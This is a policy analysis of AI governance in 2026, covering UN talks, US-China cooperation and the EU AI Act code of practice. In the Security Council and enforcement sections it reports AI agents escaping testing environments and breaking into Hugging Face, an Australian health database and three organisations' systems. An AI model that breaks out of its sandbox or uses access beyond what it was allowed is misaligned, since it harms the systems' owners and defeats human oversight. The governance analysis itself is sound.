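The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence". The first is that AI holds great promise, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries build capacity as well as gaining access. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, and that closing them will take investment and cooperation. The third is that human rights, and especially the protection of children, "must be considered" throughout the life of an AI system. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

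Few, if any, governments would reject these points. The co-chairs left open which risks matter most, how much investment is needed, who should pay for it, and whether any AI system is too dangerous to build. A ministry could also consider human rights and still buy surveillance software. The UN stresses that these are the co-chairs' own observations, not a negotiated text, so it is unclear whether every member of a bloc that never mentioned human rights would have accepted the third point.

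Harm to children is the only specific danger among the four points. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) identifies child protection as the theme that stood out, and G7 leaders had easily agreed on it three weeks before the Geneva session. The Dialogue's basic difficulty, according to the same article, is that including every country gives the forum its legitimacy but also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum they will all accept.

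### Can access to AI serve as common ground?

The three legal scholars doubt that countries can hold a useful dialogue without some agreement about what the problem is. They argue that inclusive talks at the UN normally rest on a minimum shared understanding, and that without one a dialogue becomes simultaneous monologues. They found no such understanding in human rights or in basic principles of governance. On governance, countries often called for coordination but said little about where they would meet to keep AI from threatening peace and security.

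The scholars do see one candidate, universal access to AI together with the ability to govern how people use it. Countries kept returning to the subject, it fits the UN's existing development work, and the scholars think it could produce actual commitments.

Access to AI suits an incompletely theorized agreement better than human rights do, because parties can want access for different reasons. A health ministry wants software that reads X-rays, a company wants customers, and China wants influence.

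But governments that disagree about the danger will also disagree about which systems to share. A government that fears AI-made pathogens may happily give away a model that spots crop disease but refuse to release the weights of a frontier model. A government that thinks this fear is overblown will see the refusal as a way of keeping it dependent. Governments would also have to settle who pays. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel that Tanner and colleagues quote. An agreement on access would therefore depend heavily on these two countries, and the Group of 77 itself asked only for "voluntary" financing.

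Access may be more useful as part of a trade. Countries that fear a catastrophe could pay for computing power and training for countries that fear exclusion, which could in return accept safety rules they would otherwise consider a distraction. But the countries that most want safety rules would need something to offer, and most of the computing power belongs to companies in the United States, whose president rejects international control of AI.

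### The General Assembly in September

Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026. Only five delegations had raised it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). President Donald Trump told the assembly that his country "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", he said (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects positions from countries that seldom feature in the debate about frontier models.

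| Country | What its leader or minister wanted |
|---|---|
| Türkiye | A UN convention on AI |
| Barbados | Rules that every state has had a chance to shape |
| South Africa | A role for Africa in making the rules |
| Bangladesh | Technology transfer, skills and affordable access |
| India | Each nation's right to develop its own models |
| Argentina | No regulation in advance, and limited liability for companies using AI agents |

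Two of the speakers Jahangir and Hendrix quote raised similar-sounding but quite different objections to talk of restraint. Nigeria's vice president said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia". Pakistan's foreign minister took the calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", in which a few countries or companies control access to the technology.

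Nigeria's objection is about the danger itself, so better evidence might change its mind. Pakistan's is about who caution would disadvantage, because if everyone stops at today's level of capability, the countries that are ahead stay ahead. A guarantee of access might resolve that objection, but more evidence of danger would not. Trump rejected international control as such and promised to watch the technology closely at home, so a finding that AI is more dangerous than he thinks could lead him to act alone.

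Some governments did want limits. On 21 September, Finland and Norway called for control of frontier models, with the support of 22 leaders. They asked for testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards, and asked governments to explore a new international institution.

Two days later the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of the most capable models. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises remarks by four of the speakers, who emphasised different risks. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Dario Amodei of Anthropic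 named misuse and loss of control. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, stressed keeping advanced AI under meaningful human control. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face thought the biggest risk was that only a few companies and countries have powerful AI, and warned against stories designed to frighten people.

Yet all four wanted better reporting of AI incidents. Bengio asked for a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism, Altman for fast reporting and classification, Amodei for a notification system, and Delangue for stronger disclosure standards. This is good evidence that people can agree on a procedure without agreeing on the danger, but the four had not yet had to write the definition. Delangue wanted companies to share complete records of what their agents did, which OpenAI or Anthropic may find much less attractive than sending a short notice to a government.

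Amodei also proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. But the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### A framework within a year

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked for considerably more in November. At the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, he urged governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Guterres also wanted countries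 to be more open about serious incidents and near misses.

Guterres put much of this in procedural terms, which could help countries that disagree about the risks. A country can report near misses whether it worries more about fraud or about rogue models. A testing regime is harder to agree on, because somebody has to decide what to test for.

The summit in Barbados also addressed both safety and access. Xinhua reports that participants called for an initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, and for shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. These two demands could form a trade that might satisfy Pakistan. But the final text only urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more, without naming a sum.

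The timetable is also optimistic. The Dialogue is the obvious place to discuss such a framework, but it meets for only two days in May and cannot negotiate one. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to take up the idea. If the United States refused to join, the framework would not cover most of the companies that build frontier models.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

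Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, were pursuing a much smaller agreement at the same time. They met in Beijing in May 2026, and their economic teams discussed AI in New York on 20 September. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that officials had by then proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. When Xi visited Washington that week, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents.

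*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match almost word for word. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's name for AI, while the Chinese government called them an "AI" dialogue. Both governments said they would exchange views on "risks and benefits", but neither named any risks.

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, gave more detail on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Trump and Xi were due to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen the following week. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)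 reports that, the day before leaders began to gather there, neither government had said publicly how serious an incident must be to require an alert, who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

A case from Australia suggests how such a channel could help. In September its prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics. If the database had been Chinese, officials in Beijing might well have taken the intrusion for American espionage and retaliated. A quick message from Washington explaining that a company's agent had escaped its control could have prevented that, provided Beijing believed it.

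The government receiving an alert may not believe it, because a government that really was spying would send the same message. A government whose company has lost control of a model also has reasons to keep quiet, since an alert would reveal a weakness to its rival and perhaps a secret capability. The channel would work better if the two sides had already agreed what evidence to send with an alert, such as the agent's activity records, and had practised using the channel. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow required both governments to fear an accidental war, but not to agree about communism.

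### Do the two governments fear the same things?

Some of the hope for these talks rests on the claim that both governments fear the same few extreme risks, chiefly terrorists with AI-designed weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. Their documents support part of this claim. Both governments signed the Bletchley declaration, which warns of catastrophic harm. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warns that the most powerful systems may help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, also covers the risk that AI helps people make such weapons, and the possibility that AI becomes uncontrollable.

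The overlap is weakest on loss of control. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said in Washington that the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Bessent's phrase about human judgement is close to Xi's, so American officials may be more worried than their president. But the phrase "human control" also suits two governments that want to control AI themselves, however likely they think it is to escape.

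The risks Chinese officials name also depend on the audience. Speaking to developing countries in Geneva, the Chinese ambassador talked about access and sovereignty and did not name any extreme risk. But the standards committee's framework lists uncontrollable AI alongside discrimination and disruption of the social order, so China's list of risks is not especially short. Neither China nor the United States signed the Paris Call, which names extreme risks explicitly.

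The two governments could list the same risks and still disagree about who would cause the harm. Each can plausibly see the other as a likely source of AI-driven cyberattacks. Lim and Kok describe accusations of AI theft and deep mistrust, although the experts they cite still see room to cooperate on shared vulnerabilities. The two countries will probably find it easiest to agree on dangers that come from neither government, such as a terrorist group with a pathogen or an AI agent that nobody is directing. Both have already renounced biological weapons by treaty, so Amodei's proposed ban would add little to their own duties. It would add more if it required them to test whether their companies' models could help others make such weapons.

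### Two rival clubs

The two governments are also building coalitions with other countries. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi promoted it that autumn. Tanner and colleagues report that twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for countries to cooperate on innovation, and expect its headquarters to be in Shanghai.

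The United States held its own summit a few weeks earlier for Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things AI depends on. Thirty-five countries, including the United States, signed a joint statement there in favour of growth through AI. Both powers thus recruit partners mainly by offering technology and trade, so a country's choice of group is weak evidence of what dangers it sees in AI. Some countries work with both, such as Kazakhstan, which joined Pax Silica in June and whose president attended the Shanghai conference in July, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*.

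For smaller countries, this competition may be a better source of computing power than a UN fund, because each power has a reason to offer more than the other. It is less promising for safety, because a government that attaches strict conditions to its AI exports risks losing the customer to its rival. China says the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI, but an organisation with its own members and headquarters could easily draw attention and money away from the Dialogue.

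### Autonomous weapons

Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. They meet under a treaty on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus. Unlike the Global Dialogue, these narrower talks deal with military AI and could lead to a binding agreement. Many of the participants accept that people should keep control over the use of force, but they disagree about what counts as control. One government may require an officer to approve each target, while another may consider it enough for an officer to choose the area and switch the weapon on.

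A review conference was due to consider the results in November 2026. On 24 November, Guterres told the Security Council that humans must always keep control of life-and-death decisions, and again called for negotiations on a binding treaty to start urgently, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). After twelve years of talks, these negotiations had evidently still not begun. National interests explain much of the delay, because the countries best able to build such weapons have the most to lose from a ban, and the consensus rule lets any of them block it.

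## How did the EU write one code for companies and critics who feared different things?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most capable *general-purpose AI models*, such as those behind chatbots, to assess and reduce *systemic risk*, a large-scale risk from such models to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act contains little detail on how to do this and leaves that to a *code of practice*, a voluntary text that shows companies one way to meet a legal duty. The EU invited companies and their critics to help draft the code. About a thousand people took part between September 2024 and July 2025, and they had very different ideas about what it should protect people from.

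### A duty without details

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold only a few developers had reached at the time. Developers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

Under the definition, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact, either because the models reach so many people or because of its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A lawmaker worried about discrimination could vote for "fundamental rights", and one worried about home-made pathogens could vote for "public security". But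 suppose a weak old model and a powerful new one both mark down job applicants with foreign names. The new model does more harm because more employers use it, yet the harm is arguably not specific to its advanced capabilities. The lawmakers left others to decide whether such harm counts as a systemic risk.

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but those that don't must satisfy the regulator in some other way that they comply with the Act, which is binding. *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, adds that the European Commission, the EU's executive, could have written the rules itself if no code had been ready by 2 August 2025. Anyone who walked out of the talks would still have faced rules, but with less say over them.

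This can give a company a reason to sign even if it still doubts the danger. Suppose following the code costs it 5 and it expects a benefit of only 1. It would refuse if the alternative were no rules. But if the law applies whether or not it signs, and devising its own way to comply would cost 7 in engineers, lawyers and uncertainty, signing saves it 2.

### Who wrote the code

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, one with identifying risks, one with reducing them by technical means, and one with managing them inside companies. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and participants commented on each. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

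The chairs wrote the text and nobody else could veto a sentence, so participants did not have to agree on the wording, as signatories to a summit declaration must. The chairs still needed companies to sign, because a code that every large developer refused would have been of little use.

CSIS divides the civil society participants into three groups. The first, which it calls effective altruists or long-termists, feared existential risk and wanted strict safety measures for frontier models. Consumer and human rights organisations were more concerned with privacy and fundamental rights in the near term. Organisations of rightsholders, such as authors and publishers, wanted companies to disclose which copyrighted works they train on. Industry made up about a fifth of the participants and was also divided, since it included developers of models with systemic risk, developers of other models,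 companies that build products on others' models, and the open-source community.

Civil society mostly pushed for stricter duties and industry for looser ones, but the critics did not all want the same ones. For example, testing AI models for pathogen risks would not help a novelist whose books a company had copied.

Some early compromises addressed companies' fears about the code rather than anyone's fears about AI. Companies worried that reporting an incident would expose them to lawsuits, so the second draft stated that a report was not an admission of wrongdoing. They also worried that outside testing before release would amount to a licensing system. The second draft stated that it would not, and required such testing only in certain cases. Long-termist organisations wanted to make such testing compulsory, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed. The third draft moved in their direction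 by committing developers of models with systemic risk to get an independent assessment before putting a model on the market, according to *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), an analysis by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology.

### Which risks go on the list?

The chairs also had to decide which risks every signatory would have to assess, and much of the code depended on this list. For each risk on it, a company would define levels of severity, including one it considered unacceptable, and decide how it would withhold a model if its precautions fell short. CDT pointed out that outside assessors would be required to examine only the risks the company itself had identified. A risk dropped from the list could therefore escape all of these checks.

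The first two drafts put large-scale discrimination on the list, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The second draft's section on transparency asked developers to describe how their handling of training data dealt with child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. In March 2025 the third draft moved fundamental rights, including privacy and freedom from discrimination, to a separate list of risks for "potential consideration". That list also included both kinds of imagery. A company would have to consider these risks if they were reasonably foreseeable, but would select them for full assessment only if they were specific to its model's high-impact capabilities.

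CDT objected within a week. Soon afterwards, 5Rights Foundation published *Civil society’s urgent warning*, an open letter to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. Its signatories ranged from children's rights and free speech groups to The Future Society and Pour Demain, which have since campaigned for stricter rules on loss of control and dangerous cyber capabilities.

The chairs made the change partly to ease compliance, by building on the safety frameworks that many companies already used. The open letter replied that all but one of the frameworks the chairs cited made no meaningful attempt to deal with human rights or child abuse material, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination. This is a strong reply, because a code that copied the frameworks would also adopt the companies' threat models. The companies had written them around the dangers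 they took seriously.

The chairs also argued that these harms arise more clearly in the products built on a model. For example, a hiring tool discriminates when an employer uses it to fill a particular job. The letter answered that how a company trains a model also affects the risk, and that the Act gives model developers duties even where other companies have them too. The chairs had a point, since a developer can't foresee every use of its model. But cyberattacks, which stayed on the list, also depend on how someone uses a model.

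The legal argument was about the definition of systemic risk, and each side could cite part of it. The chairs relied on the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities", while the critics relied on "fundamental rights" and on a passage elsewhere in the Act that gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples. CDT also cited research in which larger language models understood African American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against it, so discrimination can grow with a model's capabilities. But the research concerned one kind of bias, and it did not show that only the most advanced models are biased.

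Finally, the third draft stated that other laws were better suited to these risks. CDT went through them in turn.

| Law the chairs relied on | The gap CDT saw |
|---|---|
| The AI Act's own chapters on AI systems | Many products built on a model fall outside them, and the maker of a product that they do cover may be unable to fix a flaw in the model underneath |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Regulators decide case by case whether it applies to a model |
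| Digital Services Act | The duty to assess risks covers only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Digital Markets Act | It covers only designated "gatekeeper" companies and does not require them to assess risks to rights |

Later events have both strengthened and weakened CDT's case. The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports. The chapters that the chairs expected to deal with discrimination are therefore mostly not yet in force. But the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act. The policy researcher Lena-Maria Böswald, whose analysis Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, considers that law the primary framework for ChatGPT's risks to fundamental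 rights, elections and minors. She adds that it can't replace the AI Act because it does not regulate how companies build or train models.

On 25 March 2025, lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act told Virkkunen that they had never intended to make these risks optional. They included Parliament negotiators from several parties and a representative of the Spanish presidency, which had negotiated for the governments. Their explanation couldn't change the Act's definition, but the chairs were working for the Commission, which could hardly ignore the people who had written the law.

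### Two lists in the final text

The chairs settled the dispute in the first appendix of the safety chapter. Under the final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a company identifies systemic risks in four steps.

1. It lists the risks that could come from its model, under five broad types: risks to public health, to safety, to public security, to fundamental rights, and to society as a whole. The appendix gives examples, which include discrimination, loss of privacy, and child abuse material.
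2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk, such as whether the risk depends on the model's capabilities, how fast the harm would spread and whether anyone could reverse it.
3. It decides which of these risks are systemic.
4. It adds four specified risks, which it must assess whatever it concluded in the third step.

The four specified risks are these:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.** The model makes an attack or accident easier to cause, or worse.
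- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

A company's doubts therefore matter more for some risks than for others. A developer that is sure its model could never escape human control must still assess that risk, but one that thinks its model's bias is not systemic can stop after the third step if it can defend that conclusion. The final text kept the condition that a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, so the developer can argue that bias does not qualify because weaker models also discriminate. The same argument applies to abuse images, which people can make with small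 image generators.

Still, the critics got more than the third draft had offered them. A company now has to consider five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and the regulator can ask how it reached its conclusions. In effect, the two sides agreed on four dangers and, for the rest, only on a procedure for assessing them.

The factions probably came closest to agreeing on harmful manipulation. A human rights group can support listing it as a risk because the group fears rigged elections, and a long-termist can support this because a model that manipulates people might persuade them to let it escape human control.

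Lawmakers later dealt with abuse imagery more directly, amending the Act in 2026 to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people who have not consented. The ban applies from 2 December. To pass it, lawmakers only had to agree that nobody should sell such a product, and didn't have to decide whether the danger was specific to advanced capabilities.

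### Did the companies have better access?

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, alleged that large companies had privileged access to the drafting. Their main evidence was a series of separate workshops where model developers, including the big American companies, spoke directly to the chairs. Other participants mostly attended large online meetings, where they submitted written questions and voted on which ones the chairs should answer.

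The Commission had announced these workshops at the outset. It explained that the code was addressed mainly to the developers, and promised to share the minutes with the other participants. That is a reasonable argument for consulting the developers, who know what a given test costs and whether it works. It justifies the difference in access less well, because someone who reads the minutes afterwards can't contradict a company that calls a measure unworkable.

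In early 2025, CSIS warned of the opposite danger, that a code written "against" industry would have no legitimacy. It noted that civil society and independent experts greatly outnumbered industry. But their larger numbers didn't necessarily give them more influence. The signatories of the 5Rights Foundation letter feared that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up".

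Only some of the changes between drafts favoured the companies. The third draft relaxed the expectation that they would publish their safety documents, and it made assessing the risk of discrimination optional. But it also strengthened outside assessment, which many companies had resisted, and the final text restored some of the coverage of fundamental rights. The companies' freedom to refuse to sign may have mattered more than the workshops. Even if every participant had had equal time with the chairs, only the companies could have left the code without signatories.

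### Who signed and who refused

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 28 organisations that signed all three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Commission and the AI Board, on which member states sit, confirmed that the code was an adequate way to show compliance. The Commission also promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

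Meta refused to sign the code. GPAI Safeguards, a website that follows the code, quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, who objected to the "legal uncertainties" it would create and thought its measures went beyond the AI Act. These objections concern the code's legal effect and do not show whether Meta thinks the dangers are real. The site also lists Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek among the Chinese developers that did not take part.

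The code was a trade across priorities, in which each faction could find a chapter or clause that addressed its main worry. But the Commission let companies sign the chapters separately, which weakened the trade because a company could accept one side and refuse the other. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter and complained that the copyright rules overreached. It must still meet the AI Act's duties on copyright and transparency, and has to show in some other way that it does.

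Signatories have been meeting the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, in a Signatory Taskforce since January 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes the Taskforce's meeting on 17 July. The AI Office explained how companies could study people's use of a model after release to find risks that their tests had missed. Participants also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which a company may include in its safety framework. These clauses let the company go ahead with a more capable model if a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office insisted that companies use them only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. A company can invoke such a clause without disputing the danger, because it only has to argue that someone else has already created that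 danger.

The code also gives signatories a reason to work together on forecasts. Each must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its existing models have reached, and explain its assumptions. It may draw on forecasts made with other developers. Companies that disagree about the pace of progress would have to give dates for their predictions, and the AI Office could later see who was right. The Taskforce is an obvious place to compare these forecasts, but the critics who took part in the drafting are not members of it.

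Critics do have a place on the Act's Advisory Forum. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Forum's members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT's European office and an executive at a Portuguese AI company as co-chairs in November 2026. The Forum advises on the Act as a whole, while the companies in the Taskforce discuss particular measures of the code with the officials who will enforce the Act.

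### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, recalls in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision was very cooperative during that year. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

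Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports, citing Virkkunen, that the Commission used these requests to ask some of the most advanced developers how they stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. A company that persistently fails to reply risks a fine, and one that breaks the Act's rules can be fined up to 3% of its annual turnover.

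These topics match the concerns of the long-termists and the rightsholders fairly well, but none is specifically about discrimination. According to Xinhua, the Commission counts threats to fundamental rights among the dangers that the most advanced developers must address, and it may yet ask about them. So far, though, the groups that fought to put discrimination on the compulsory list appear to have been right about how much the list would matter.

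Two incidents have since tested how the Act deals with loss of control. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, and one of Anthropic's models gained access to the systems of three organisations during testing. Both companies had signed the code. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told the developers to "get their house in order". Regnier called the Act "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and said the Commission could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases.

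Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which might open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

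Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act applies to a model that escapes from a testing environment, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release. People familiar with the Commission's thinking suggest that the companies could still be at fault for failing to assess risks during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the law reaches that far. Lawmakers seem to have assumed in their threat model that harm begins when a company puts a model on the market, but in these incidents it began earlier.

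The regulator is also small. At the European Commission's AI Office, 40 of the 140 staff work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*), and they supervise companies with thousands of engineers. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In November, The Future Society, Pour Demain and CeSIA urged EU leaders in an open letter to enforce the code fully. They pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

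### Was it the law or a shared diagnosis?

Some of the agreement existed before the drafting began. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared the third draft's safety measures with the public documents of more than a dozen AI companies, and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. Many developers had already promised to test for dangerous capabilities, so a duty to do so required little change from them. But similar practices don't prove that the companies agreed about the risks, because they can run the same test for different reasons.

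The chairs found wording that both companies and critics could accept, but the two sides did not agree on which risks were most serious. If they had agreed, the chairs would probably not have needed two lists. Children's rights groups still thought that developers should always assess the risk of abuse imagery, but the final text let a developer conclude that this risk was not systemic.

The law explains more, because it gave companies that doubted the dangers a reason to sign: refusing would not free them from the duties. It also helped the critics, who could not offer the companies money or withhold a signature that mattered. They could point to the words "fundamental rights" in the Act and get the lawmakers who had negotiated it to back them. When governments left human rights out of the New Delhi declaration, nobody could appeal to a law that required their inclusion.

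The law had this effect only because companies expected the Commission to enforce it, and some evidently expected less enforcement than others. Meta judged that it could do without the code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that a signatory may withdraw at any time, so the other signatories can reconsider once they see what happens to OpenAI and Anthropic. If the research exemption protects both companies, other developers will learn that signing commits them to little. If the Commission fines the two, some developers may prefer to be outside the code, as Meta is, although the law would still apply to them.

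The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, so the next review is due by the summer of 2027. Companies and critics can then argue about the two lists again, this time with evidence of which risks companies chose to assess.

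## What happens to critics and affected groups in voluntary forums?

Critics of the EU's code of practice complained that companies had better access to the drafting, but the critics could at least appeal to a law. Most talks about AI rules have no such law. They often take place in a *multistakeholder forum*, where companies, governments, civil society and experts deliberate together. Anyone who dislikes the result can ignore it. The table compares four talks of roughly this kind with a Hollywood labour negotiation, where refusing to agree was expensive.

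| Talks | Who took part | Main dispute | If the talks failed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US facial recognition code, 2014–16 | Companies, trade groups, privacy advocates | Whether companies must ask before identifying people | Companies could carry on in most states; advocates could turn to state laws | Advocates left and a weak code appeared without them |
| EU ethics guidelines, 2018–19 | 52 experts, half of them from industry | Whether to rule out some uses of AI | Companies faced no new duty; critics could object in public | Guidelines without "red lines" |
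| Partnership on AI, 2019–20 | Companies, nonprofits, academics | Whether the forum changed what companies did | Everyone could carry on as before | Access Now resigned |
| British copyright code, 2023–24 | AI developers, media and arts organisations | Training on copyrighted work | Both sides could wait for Parliament or the courts | No code |
| Hollywood writers' contract, 2023 | Writers' union, studios | How studios may use AI | Studios lost productions; writers lost pay | Binding limits on AI |

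### Permission to recognise a face

In February 2014 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, began talks on commercial facial recognition. NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process* gives the goal as a "voluntary, enforceable code of conduct". Companies could choose whether to adopt the code, but regulators could enforce it against those that did.

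In June 2015, after a dozen meetings, all nine privacy advocates who had taken part throughout walked out. They thought that in many situations companies should need a person's permission to use facial recognition. In a joint statement published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015), they described the extreme case they had put to the companies, in which a company tracks someone walking down a public street and identifies them by name, although the person has never heard of the company. The industry side would not agree to require permission even then.

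An industry representative quoted in AFP's *Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition tech* (2015) saw less disagreement between the two sides. The representative said "We all want the same outcome" and predicted consensus on transparency, notice, data security and control over sharing face data with outsiders.

The remaining participants produced almost exactly that a year later, having dropped the goal of an enforceable code. NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use* "encouraged" companies to tell people about the technology and to let them control some sharing of their data. It asked companies to consider whether people's enrolment was voluntary, but not to get consent. It also excluded security uses, so a shop could check every customer's face against a list of suspected shoplifters and still follow the code.

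Susan Grant of the Consumer Federation of America wrote in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw* (2015) that companies had "no incentive" to accept anything that might constrain their business. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski develops this argument in *When the Default Is No Penalty* (2016) using the idea of a *penalty default*, a rule that applies if talks fail and that a party dislikes enough to bargain seriously to avoid it. She argues that American privacy law was too thin to provide one. Companies might even have seen the talks as the penalty, since a code would give them duties they did not otherwise have.

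Illinois and Texas already required consent, and The Intercept (2015) reported that their laws covered one in eight Americans. But a law is a weak threat if nobody enforces it, and the Texas Attorney General first sued under the Texas law in 2022. The suit accused Meta of running facial recognition for more than a decade on virtually every face in photographs uploaded to Facebook. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion. Fortune (2024) adds that in 2021 a judge had approved a $650 million settlement over similar claims by Illinois users. These laws cost Meta money whether or not it agreed with the advocates about the harm.

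### The red lines that disappeared

The European Commission's expert group on AI published its ethics guidelines in April 2019, after nine months of work. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, count 26 people from companies and their lobby associations among the group's 52 members, but only four ethics experts. The group had asked two members to define red lines, things nobody in Europe should do with AI. The two were Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. After several workshops, they proposed ruling out, among other things, research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens and automatic identification by facial recognition.

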